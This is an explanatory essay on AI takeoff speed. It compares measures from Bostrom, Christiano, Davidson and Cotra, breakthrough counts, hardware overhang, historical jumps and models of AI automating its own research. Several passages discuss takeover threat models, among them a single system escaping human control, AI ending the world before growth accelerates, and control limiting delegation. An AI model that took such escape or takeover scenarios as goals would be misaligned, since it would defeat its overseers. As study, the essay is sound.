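# What Determines the Speed of AI Takeoff

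## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

AI takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how quickly it happens. Human-level AI, sometimes called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Researchers have variously argued that takeoff could take decades, a few years, or days. Some of them disagree less than they seem to, because they use "fast" and "slow" for different quantities.

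Takeoff speed matters mainly because it determines how long people have to react. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) points out that a gradual transition may let people step in if the first systems have design flaws. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* for the funder Open Philanthropy adds that a fast takeoff leaves less time for clear evidence of danger to appear and for rivals to catch up with the leader. A fast takeoff also shortens the period in which safety researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do serious harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that institutions would have to settle large questions far faster than their usual procedures allow.

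### Four measures

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the debate much of its vocabulary, measured takeoff as the time between a machine reaching roughly human level and reaching what he called strong superintelligence. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) quotes him as defining strong superintelligence by comparison with "contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal", so a machine that beats every individual expert, but not humanity as a whole, does not qualify. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories fit badly with the older terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff. Sarma uses "soft" for a transition over many months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

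In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output, which requires no judgement about how intelligent a machine is. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and over some complete eight-year period before it first doubles within two years. Otherwise takeoff is fast. The four years must end before the one year begins. Without that condition any growing economy would pass, because the four years leading up to the end of a one-year doubling always include that doubling. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% recently. Barnett notes a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

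Davidson quantified the test as the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. If output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. From historical estimates of world output, he calculated ratios between 2 and 3 for the four doublings from 1100 to 1913, and below 2 for the five since. His best guess was that AI would produce a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with more than a 20% chance of one above 8. He also tracks a simpler measure, how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

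For his main measure, though, Davidson went back to capability and started the clock earlier than Bostrom had. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) asks how many years separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Each word carries a condition:

- The percentage counts tasks by their economic value. A task's weight is the share of all earnings that people received for doing it in 2020.
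- "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI, and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" asks for more than skill. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does the task.

Davidson says the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and AI may already have transformed the economy by 50%. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add around $10 trillion a year.

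Davidson therefore stops measuring at about the point where Bostrom starts. He chose the earlier period because he thinks the larger disagreement is about what happens on the way to human-level AI. His simulations gave a median of about three years for that period, and he guessed that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than one year. A takeoff estimate quoted from Davidson without its start and end points could refer to either period.

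The most recent of the four measures covers progress in physical technology rather than computers. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines a year of progress as the average yearly improvement that scientists and engineers have made in batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technologies over roughly the last 20 years. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in those fields, and asks how many of these years of progress each calendar year after that would contain.

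On the fast view, AI that automates AI research improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, this feedback also needs robots and factories to make the chips and machines, so the world takes years to become unrecognisable. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the catastrophic risks of AI expect no takeoff at all, because they think AI will speed up research modestly or merely keep it from slowing down.

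Cotra chose this measure because the meanings of "AGI" and "superintelligence" vary. She observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use the term for a weaker system, which makes the takeoff they expect afterwards look longer than it would under a stricter definition. Her measure is hard to apply in practice, because someone would have to decide how to combine different improvements, such as a better battery and a better rocket, into one total. She uses it to compare views rather than to report data.

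### Arrival, jumps, concentration and adoption

When human-level AI arrives and how fast AI improves afterwards are separate questions. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for an early arrival and a slow takeoff, which makes sense only if the two can vary separately. They are still linked, in two opposing ways. Davidson reasons that if the difficulty of building human-level AI is fixed, a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up research. But nobody knows the difficulty, and if it turns out to be low, human-level AI arrives sooner and takeoff is also faster.

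Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding proponent of fast takeoff, disagreed about this link. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. In an online discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that the impact comes sooner only relative to when superintelligence is within reach, and that this date isn't fixed. He argued that slow-takeoff views usually put the large impact later, counting from the present. Yudkowsky is right about calendar dates, but Christiano's claim still holds if it means that weaker AI changes the world before superintelligence does.

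Speed is also different from discontinuity, a sudden jump in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted. Katja Grace, whose definition Barnett reproduces, measures the size of a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. Progress can be fast without any jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous, with no point much higher than the point a millimetre away.

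The difference matters most when the measure is economic. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* warns that AI can advance steadily while it is still too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of world output and that this part grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%. After a little over two years, total output is only about a fifth higher, but it doubles over the next twelve months. No four-year doubling came first, so this counts as "fast" by Christiano's test, although the AI sector stayed on trend throughout. Whether something counts as a jump also depends on which trend one extrapolates. Barnett gives the example of the nineteenth century, when technology progressed far faster than an extrapolation from the eighteenth would have suggested.

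Takeoffs also differ in concentration, meaning whether one project ends up with most of the capability or many projects stay roughly level. Yudkowsky's original hard takeoff, also known as "foom", combined great speed with a single system that outgrows the rest of the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson rejected the idea of a single dominant system. Readers often classify his view as "slow" for that reason, but Barnett says this is inaccurate because Hanson thinks machine intelligence could make the economy double within months. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, treats the questions separately and sets out where several people stand on each. An intelligence explosion, in the first row of the table, is rapidly accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI.

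| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around human-level AI, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| World economy afterwards | Accelerates without limit in sight, no significant doublings on the way | Accelerates in the same way, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
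| Capability spread over many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson and the sceptic give the same answer in every row except the one about growth, where they differ widely. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about what comes before it and who ends up with the results.

Adoption adds a further delay between AI's capabilities and their effects. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products contain it; and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between these dates can be long or short. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity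 gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. According to the report, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be correct.

Davidson distinguishes the takeoff speed of capabilities from that of impact, and notes that either can be faster. Regulation might hold back very capable systems and then loosen over decades, which would slow the impact. Alternatively, adoption delays might shrink as AI improves, so that its effects arrive closer together than the improvements that caused them. Impact also depends on physical equipment. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and the level of technology stay fixed.

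### A hard case

The four measures can give different answers about whether a takeoff is fast. For example, a laboratory might develop human-level AI in January and superintelligence in June but keep the system to itself, while the economy outside grows at its usual 3% and factories make much the same goods as the year before.

| Measure | Verdict in June |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock time | Moderate, because it took months and not days |
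| Christiano's doublings | None yet: it depends on what output does next |
| Davidson's 20% to 100% | Depends on how quickly AI got to human level before January |
| Cotra's years of progress per year | Not fast, so long as physical technology keeps its old pace |

Only Bostrom's measure directly reflects what happened in the laboratory, and even it does not classify the takeoff as fast. Sarma would still say that it measures the right thing, because takeoff speed refers to the change in the AI's intelligence, not to the changes people notice around them. He thinks the metaphor of an explosion misleads people into expecting visible upheaval. He also argues that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, since a more intelligent system acts with more information and skill. That argument holds only if, as he assumes, the system's designers gave it the right goals and those goals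 stay stable. Without that assumption, a lack of visible disruption is not reassuring.

Christiano's test can't be applied until the system's effect on output is known. If the laboratory releases its system and output doubles within the following year, the takeoff was fast. If scarce equipment and regulation slow the effects enough that output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, the takeoff was slow. Yudkowsky expects a similar case with a worse ending, in which world output stays on trend until AI abruptly ends the world. He accepts that this would be classified as fast, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling. Kokotajlo concludes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI might take over before economic growth accelerates, which would make output a poor warning sign. Davidson concedes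 this, so he puts more weight on his capability measures than on output.

Davidson's own measure works well despite the secrecy, because it is based on what AI *could* readily automate, whether or not anyone has let it do so. It is less suited to the months from January to June, which fall after its endpoint unless the laboratory has only enough computing power to run a few copies of the AI. In that case, AI can perform every cognitive task in January but cannot yet automate them all, so takeoff is still under way by Davidson's measure.

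Cotra's measure would show almost nothing at this stage, even if the fast view she describes is correct. On that view, physical technology hardly advances while the software improves, then advances in a burst afterwards. Her measure can therefore distinguish the fast view from the sceptical one only once that burst has happened or failed to happen.

The choice of measure should depend on the concern. Someone concerned about what a laboratory might lose control of, or gain control over, needs a measure based on AI capabilities, while someone planning for employment or public finances can use economic output. Capabilities are harder to measure. Statistical offices already publish growth rates, but Davidson acknowledges that there is currently no straightforward way to measure the share of tasks AI could automate.

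### Effort divided by resistance

To ask what determines the speed, Bostrom wrote it as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

He calls the effort "optimization power" and the resistance "recalcitrance." Effort includes the work of human researchers and, increasingly, of the AI itself. Resistance is higher when the same effort produces less improvement.

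Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, shows how much depends on the bottom half of the ratio. Write *I* for the AI's intelligence, and let effort be *aI* + *b*, where *b* is the steady contribution of outsiders and *aI* is the AI's own, which grows as the AI does. If resistance is a constant *k*, then

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / *k*

and intelligence grows exponentially, since every gain adds to the effort behind the next one. Now let resistance rise with intelligence as well, as *cI* + *d*, because the easy improvements go first. As *I* becomes large, the constants *b* and *d* cease to matter and the rate settles towards *a*/*c*, a fixed number. The AI still works harder on itself every year, but the problems get harder in proportion, and intelligence grows along a straight line.

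According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected resistance to rise when people try to raise intelligence through diet, drugs or better networks, which contradicts Benthall's claim that he does not mention the possibility of resistance increasing with intelligence. For AI, Bostrom thought resistance was more likely to hold steady or fall, because a single missing insight might complete a system whose other parts were ready, developers might buy far more hardware, or the machine might read the whole internet. He expected effort to rise at the same time, at first because success attracts money and later because the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that a slow one remained possible. One participant in the discussion below the guide objected that developers would probably have used up the cheap hardware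 and the free text on the way to human level, leaving neither for rapid gains afterwards. Developers have since trained large language models on much of the public internet with as much computing power as they can afford, which supports this objection.

A weakness of the ratio is that Bostrom, as Benthall notes, gave no units for intelligence, effort or resistance. The shape of a growth curve means little unless we know what the vertical axis measures, because growth that is exponential on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. The ratio is also "true by definition", as *Superintelligence 6* puts it, so it can't be wrong. It is still useful for sorting claims about how effort or resistance will change, which can be wrong.

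Technical barriers raise resistance, the denominator of the ratio. A barrier is anything developers must still overcome, whether a missing idea (a breakthrough) or a slow or scarce input (a bottleneck), such as computing power or physical tests. Resistance may drop abruptly when developers find the last missing idea.

AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, belong mainly in the top half. A company that runs a hundred thousand of them on AI research adds to its research effort, minus the effort they waste by duplicating or obstructing one another's work.

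Control means keeping an AI system's behaviour within limits its developers set, whatever the system's goals. It can change both effort and resistance. Developers who cannot trust their AI may keep it away from the research that would improve it, which lowers effort, and may put every new version through long checks, which raises resistance. Better control methods would let them hand over more of the work and check it faster.

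All of this concerns capability. The measures based on output and physical technology also depend on how much the AI's capabilities change the world outside the laboratory, which some of the same factors affect. For example, a law that kept a finished superintelligence out of factories and hospitals might not make the next improvement any harder to find, but it would slow takeoff by both Christiano's measure and Cotra's.

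## The number of technical barriers that remain

The number of missing ideas may affect how much easier AI becomes to improve once developers find the last one. If human-level AI is only one or two breakthroughs away, each must close a large part of the remaining gap, and the last could produce a sudden jump in capability.

### The argument from few breakthroughs

The project Modeling Transformative AI Risk, which published *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, built the argument into its model. Its steps are:

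1. A fixed gap in capability separates today's AI from human-level AI.
2. Developers will close the gap with some number of breakthroughs, all of roughly the same size.
3. Each breakthrough therefore closes a share of the gap equal to one divided by that number.
4. So the fewer breakthroughs remain, the more of the gap the last one closes.

If AI needs two more breakthroughs of equal size to reach human level, the last one closes half the gap between current AI and human-level AI. If it needs twenty, the last one closes only 5% of the gap, so the AI that exists just before it is already almost as useful as human-level AI.

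The project used the history of the field to decide what counts as few. It tentatively counted three major paradigms so far: knowledge engineering, in which people write rules for the machine; deep search, in which a program examines many possible moves; and deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data. It guessed that there had been about ten times as many smaller breakthroughs, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. An "intermediate" number means about as many still to come as there have been so far, or somewhat more.

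| Remaining before human-level AI | New paradigms | Smaller breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 |

The number of breakthroughs still needed depends partly on the route. Deep learning with ordinary improvements should need fewer than whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain's workings in software. The project also expects more breakthroughs if improvements are hard to make near the human level, or if few environments push a learning system towards general intelligence, because developers would then have to work out how to build such environments. Its last piece of evidence is the expected date of arrival, since anyone confident that human-level AI is close must think that little remains to be discovered.

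The project quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who named four conceptual breakthroughs still to come: understanding language and common sense, learning that accumulates as human culture does, discovering hierarchy, and managing mental activity, which includes deciding what to think about next. Four would fall in the "few" band. But the project suspects that each of Russell's items is larger than the breakthroughs it counts and might stand for a series of them, which could move his list into the "intermediate" band.

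The project says it has no settled definition of a fundamental breakthrough, and no estimate of how many it would take to make a jump unlikely. The definition matters because counts of past breakthroughs differ. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists six landmark discoveries on the way to modern language models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the step-by-step reasoning of 2024. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* counts four major breakthroughs. "About as many again" could mean four, six or thirty more breakthroughs.

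### Missing gears and spare hardware

The last of many steps can also produce a large jump in ability if it supplies a part that the others need to work. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page about the takeoff debate, contrasts this with the "secret sauce" view, in which the final piece is a great insight. A missing gear can be a minor design change. The wiki's example is brain emulation, where completing 99% of the work would presumably give far less than 99% of the abilities.

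Suppose an AI has five components and succeeds at a task only if all of them work. Four work 95% of the time and the fifth works 10% of the time, so the AI succeeds in about 8% of its attempts (0.95⁴ × 0.10). Raising the fifth component to 95% would increase the success rate to 77%, while making any one of the other four perfect would leave it below 9%.

Overall success jumps only if the weak component improves all at once. If developers raise it to 20%, then 40%, 60%, 80% and finally 95% over several years, overall success rises to 16%, 33%, 49%, 65% and 77%. The argument therefore applies only to a component that is either present or absent, or one that developers neglect until the rest are ready.

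Short range kept early planes from speeding up travel across the Atlantic. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Planes got faster over the following years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing until 1919. The first to do so crossed about four times faster than the fastest passenger liner, even though speed and range had both improved step by step. A similar threshold produced the jump from bombers to intercontinental missiles, and Grace thinks people who followed rocket speeds could have predicted it. Anyone who knows which part of an AI system is holding back the rest could make a similar forecast.

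A technical component that arrives late has a greater effect if there is a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power exists than the first human-level AI needs. The AI's owner can then immediately run a great many copies, or run them very fast. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) describes why people expect an overhang. Searching for a workable design probably takes much more computing power than training one system, and training takes much more than running it, so a developer with enough computing power for the search would also have enough to run many copies.

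AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, does not think hardware overhang causes a jump by itself, because new software usually replaces software that was only slightly worse and already ran on the same machines. The risk-modelling project agrees, because if AI approaches human level gradually, slightly weaker systems use up the spare hardware on the way. Overhang enlarges a jump that has some other cause, such as a missing gear.

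### Problems with the premises

The assumption that breakthroughs are of equal size is the easiest to attack. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points to a large literature which finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. He also proposes a test of whether AI is an exception. If progress in machine learning came in unusually large lumps, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. Citations follow nearly the same distribution in most disciplines once adjusted for each field's average, and Hanson expects machine learning to follow it too. He concedes that the test would not work if citations depend only on an advance's rank within its field, not its size.

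The number of barriers is a weaker guide to the size of the largest jump if the barriers differ in size. Cutting the gap to human-level AI into twenty pieces at random points gives a largest piece that averages 18% of the gap, over three times the 5% for equal pieces. But if the order is random too, the largest piece has only a one-in-twenty chance of coming last, so a big jump is more likely on the way to human-level AI than at the final step.

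A laboratory can also gain several breakthroughs at once. Suppose four remain, each worth a quarter of the gap, and four laboratories find one each and keep it secret. The first laboratory to learn the other three could close the whole gap at once. If all four publish, every laboratory advances in smaller steps. In this case, the size of the jump depends as much on secrecy as on the number of ideas.

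People also tend to recognise breakthroughs late. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. Freethink argues that the celebrated advances were new uses of old ideas, and that each mattered because it let AI learn from a new source of data, such as a large collection of labelled pictures or the text of the internet. If that is right, the idea that will close the gap may already be in print. Russell's list has the same difficulty. Language models have since dealt with much of its first item, largely because developers made one kind of network bigger, without first solving common sense as a separate problem.

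The gap isn't fixed either. The project notes that there may be many routes to human-level AI, and that researchers can substitute computing power for new ideas and vice versa. Researchers keep scaling up while they wait for a new idea, so the idea may add less by the time they find it.

Finally, the argument is about the size of jumps in capability rather than the time they take. A low count of remaining breakthroughs suggests that human-level AI will arrive early, but takeoff could still be slow. Suppose that two equal breakthroughs remain in one world and each takes eight years, while twenty remain in another and each takes six months. If each share of the gap corresponds to the same share of cognitive tasks, AI in the first world goes from below Davidson's 20% mark to 50% in year 8, and reaches 100% in year 16. In the second world, it reaches 20% in year 2 and 100% in year 10. Takeoff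 lasts eight years in both worlds on Davidson's measure, although it consists of two large jumps in the first and is nearly smooth in the second. Human-level AI also arrives six years later in the world with fewer breakthroughs.

### How often technologies jump

Grace reported that AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in the history of 38 technological trends and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps. The group counted a jump as large if it equalled more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The ten events included the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at far higher temperatures than earlier materials.

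About 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump. AI Impacts (2015) explains that it chose trends it thought might contain jumps, so this figure probably overstates how common they are and is at best a loose upper bound. Whether a jump appears also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while earlier explosives had taken a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT. Yet per dollar, nuclear weapons were not clearly better than ordinary explosives. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged two large discontinuities each, compared with 0.3 for all other trends.

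The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 2% over twenty years. But such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend. The 14% is arguably the better guide to takeoff, because a takeoff would fit an enormous amount of progress into a few years, and a yearly rate doesn't reflect that.

Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one of these changes coincided with a discontinuity of some size. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, so even a modest jump would matter for takeoff speed. The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, had no substantial discontinuities. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of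 its trend.

Google DeepMind's plan for safe development relies on this history and would fail if AI went from chatbot to replacement for all human work in one step. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort rise. It doesn't assume that they rise smoothly over calendar time, so if automated researchers multiplied the research effort, AI could improve very quickly without violating the assumption.

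Their main conceptual argument is that large research fields split into many subproblems. If every subproblem must be solved for the whole to work, then after one is solved, the others still limit progress. If one solution can substitute for another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, which is steadier than the individual contributions. Researchers also take the easy gains first, which leaves fewer large ones.

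The first part of this argument does not hold for the last unsolved subproblem, because solving it removes the only remaining limit, as in the missing-gear case. Shah and colleagues' argument is therefore strong only if researchers improve all the essential parts together. Their best evidence that this has happened so far comes from tests of actual models. They cite work that predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Another study is much less reassuring, with errors of up to 20 points when predicting broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power.

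Performance on single tasks improves less steadily. Models sometimes show almost no ability at a task until they reach a certain size and then improve quickly, which researchers call emergence. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. GPT-3 did so on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up large models. Each jump came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute, and models trained with intermediate amounts might have shown more gradual improvement.

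Part of the suddenness comes from how performance is measured. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its jobs, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Errors per step may fall steadily, yet an employer sees the system become usable. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the share of jobs finished is often the measure that matters, and that steady progress on errors per step may not help predict it. They still think such thresholds will have little effect, because other technologies also have thresholds and seldom improve suddenly.

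None of this evidence covers a change of paradigm. The model tests come from existing deep learning, and Shah and colleagues say that a large enough shift could bring new subproblems and a different rate of progress, which would force them to rethink their whole approach. They consider such a shift unlikely because the current paradigm has the money, the trained people and the results. Those who expect a jump could accept all the test results, and mostly disagree with them about how likely such a shift is.

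### What may still be missing

A count of zero falls in the "few" band, but it implies nearly the opposite of a count of one. A single remaining breakthrough would close the whole gap to human-level AI, causing a jump in capability. With none remaining, the pace of progress would depend on how fast developers add computing power, data and engineering. A jump could then happen only if a small increase in computing power produced a much larger gain in capability than earlier trends predicted. Otherwise, those trends should hold until AI reaches human level, and no small group with a new idea should overtake the companies with the most chips.

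So far the trends have held. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reported in 2026 that there was little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Several prominent researchers nevertheless think that something is missing, though they do not agree on what:

- Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants systems that learn an abstract model of how the world works and use it to predict the results of their actions.
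- David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, wants AI that learns from its own trial and error, without human data.
- Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, wants to combine language models with explicit concepts that the system can revise. Otherwise, he believes, they will never produce truly new ideas.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at an event reported by Workday that current models lack "fast weights", connections that change while the model is running.

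These could be four breakthroughs or fewer. LeCun, Silver and Hinton all want machines that keep learning from experience, and one method might satisfy all three. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to the publication Transformer. Otherwise, he thought, existing techniques might be enough with some innovation. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as betting that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. By the equal-size argument, one or two missing ideas would mean a huge final jump. But Hassabis's and Altman's companies are still scaling in the meantime, so much less of the gap may remain when those ideas come.

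Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, thinks the final jump will be as large as the argument implies. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is that the human cortex consists of about a hundred million similar units, its design has to fit in a small genome, and people with brains of that one design invented farming, science and rockets. He guesses that once someone finds the core and it does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. The world would then have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies, an extreme hardware overhang.

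One objection is that a simple core can take a long time to turn into a working system. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a 30-page guide could describe much of how modern language models work, yet they took many years to develop. It also suggests that developers might combine the new method with language models, which would make the transition smoother. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* on the forum LessWrong, one participant observed that several rival architectures have matched the transformer without substantially beating it, and concluded that most gains come from scale. Another answered that the rivals may share a limitation because they share an approach. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves the brain as Byrnes's main evidence, and nobody knows how much of the brain's detail an AI would need.

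Byrnes also considered the objection that, with so much money at stake, someone would have found the core already. He replied that a million-dollar prize had not yet led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover. He also predicted that language models will contribute to the search for the next paradigm only as earlier research tools did. If they contribute much more than that, the remaining breakthroughs may come in quick succession, however many there are.

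Astral Codex Ten argues that a missing paradigm probably would not change the forecast much. It applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next event equals the time since the last one. If the last event was *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*t* + *a*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. The blog predicts that the new paradigm would take over where language models stall and that progress would continue at the same rate.

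The last step of the blog's argument does not follow from the reasons given for it. According to the blog, most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and a future paradigm could skip that stage because the computing power already exists. But a method that got five years' worth of scaling in a few months would jump ahead instead of continuing at the old rate, unless it was so poor at first that it needed all that computing power just to catch up with the language models it replaced.

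## Whether AI that does AI research speeds itself up

The number of missing ideas matters less if AI can find them itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good took for granted that each machine would build a better successor.

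Repeated self-improvement alone doesn't produce an explosion, because later improvements may be harder to find. A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, compares machine design with computer chess, which shows diminishing returns. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky observed that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones, so people had little more than intuition to settle the question.

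Several such models now exist, and part of the process they describe is already under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It adds that no AI can yet design and build its own successor without people, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act.

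### How the loop works

The most influential recent model leaves out new chips altogether. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the stock of computing hardware stayed fixed. Software here includes network designs, training methods, training data, and the programs around a model that let it use tools. The loop then runs as follows:

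1. AI systems do research and find a way to improve AI software.
2. The same chips can now do more work, so the developer runs more AI researchers, or better ones.
3. This larger workforce looks for the next improvement.
4. The next improvement takes more work to find, because the workforce found the easier ones first.

Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster.

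The pace of progress would jump once when AI first replaces human researchers, whether or not it kept accelerating afterwards. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI gets out of a given set of chips, was doubling about every six months. They guessed that full automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two, because AI would supply far more research labour than people do.

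Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first researcher needs two papers to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first of these and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead takes 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and later doublings come faster. All the doublings would then fit into eight months, however many there are.

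### The threshold

Eth and Davidson capture the contest between workforce and difficulty in one number, the returns to research, *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Let *S* be efficiency and *E* be all the research effort so far, and set both to 1 at the start. Then

*S* = *E*^*r*

To double *S*, researchers must multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the effort it supplies each month is proportional to *S*, so the workforce is twice as productive during each doubling as during the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra productivity gives

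time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

| *r* | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | A straight line |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | Exponential |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | Runaway |

The threshold is *r* = 1. The top row matches Benthall's case of an AI whose problems get harder in proportion to its intelligence. In the bottom row, if the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35 months. The infinite series adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 months, at which point efficiency theoretically becomes infinite.

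Research gets harder in every row of the table, including the one where progress keeps accelerating. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore can't rule out an explosion unless it also shows that the difficulty is growing faster than the workforce is improving.

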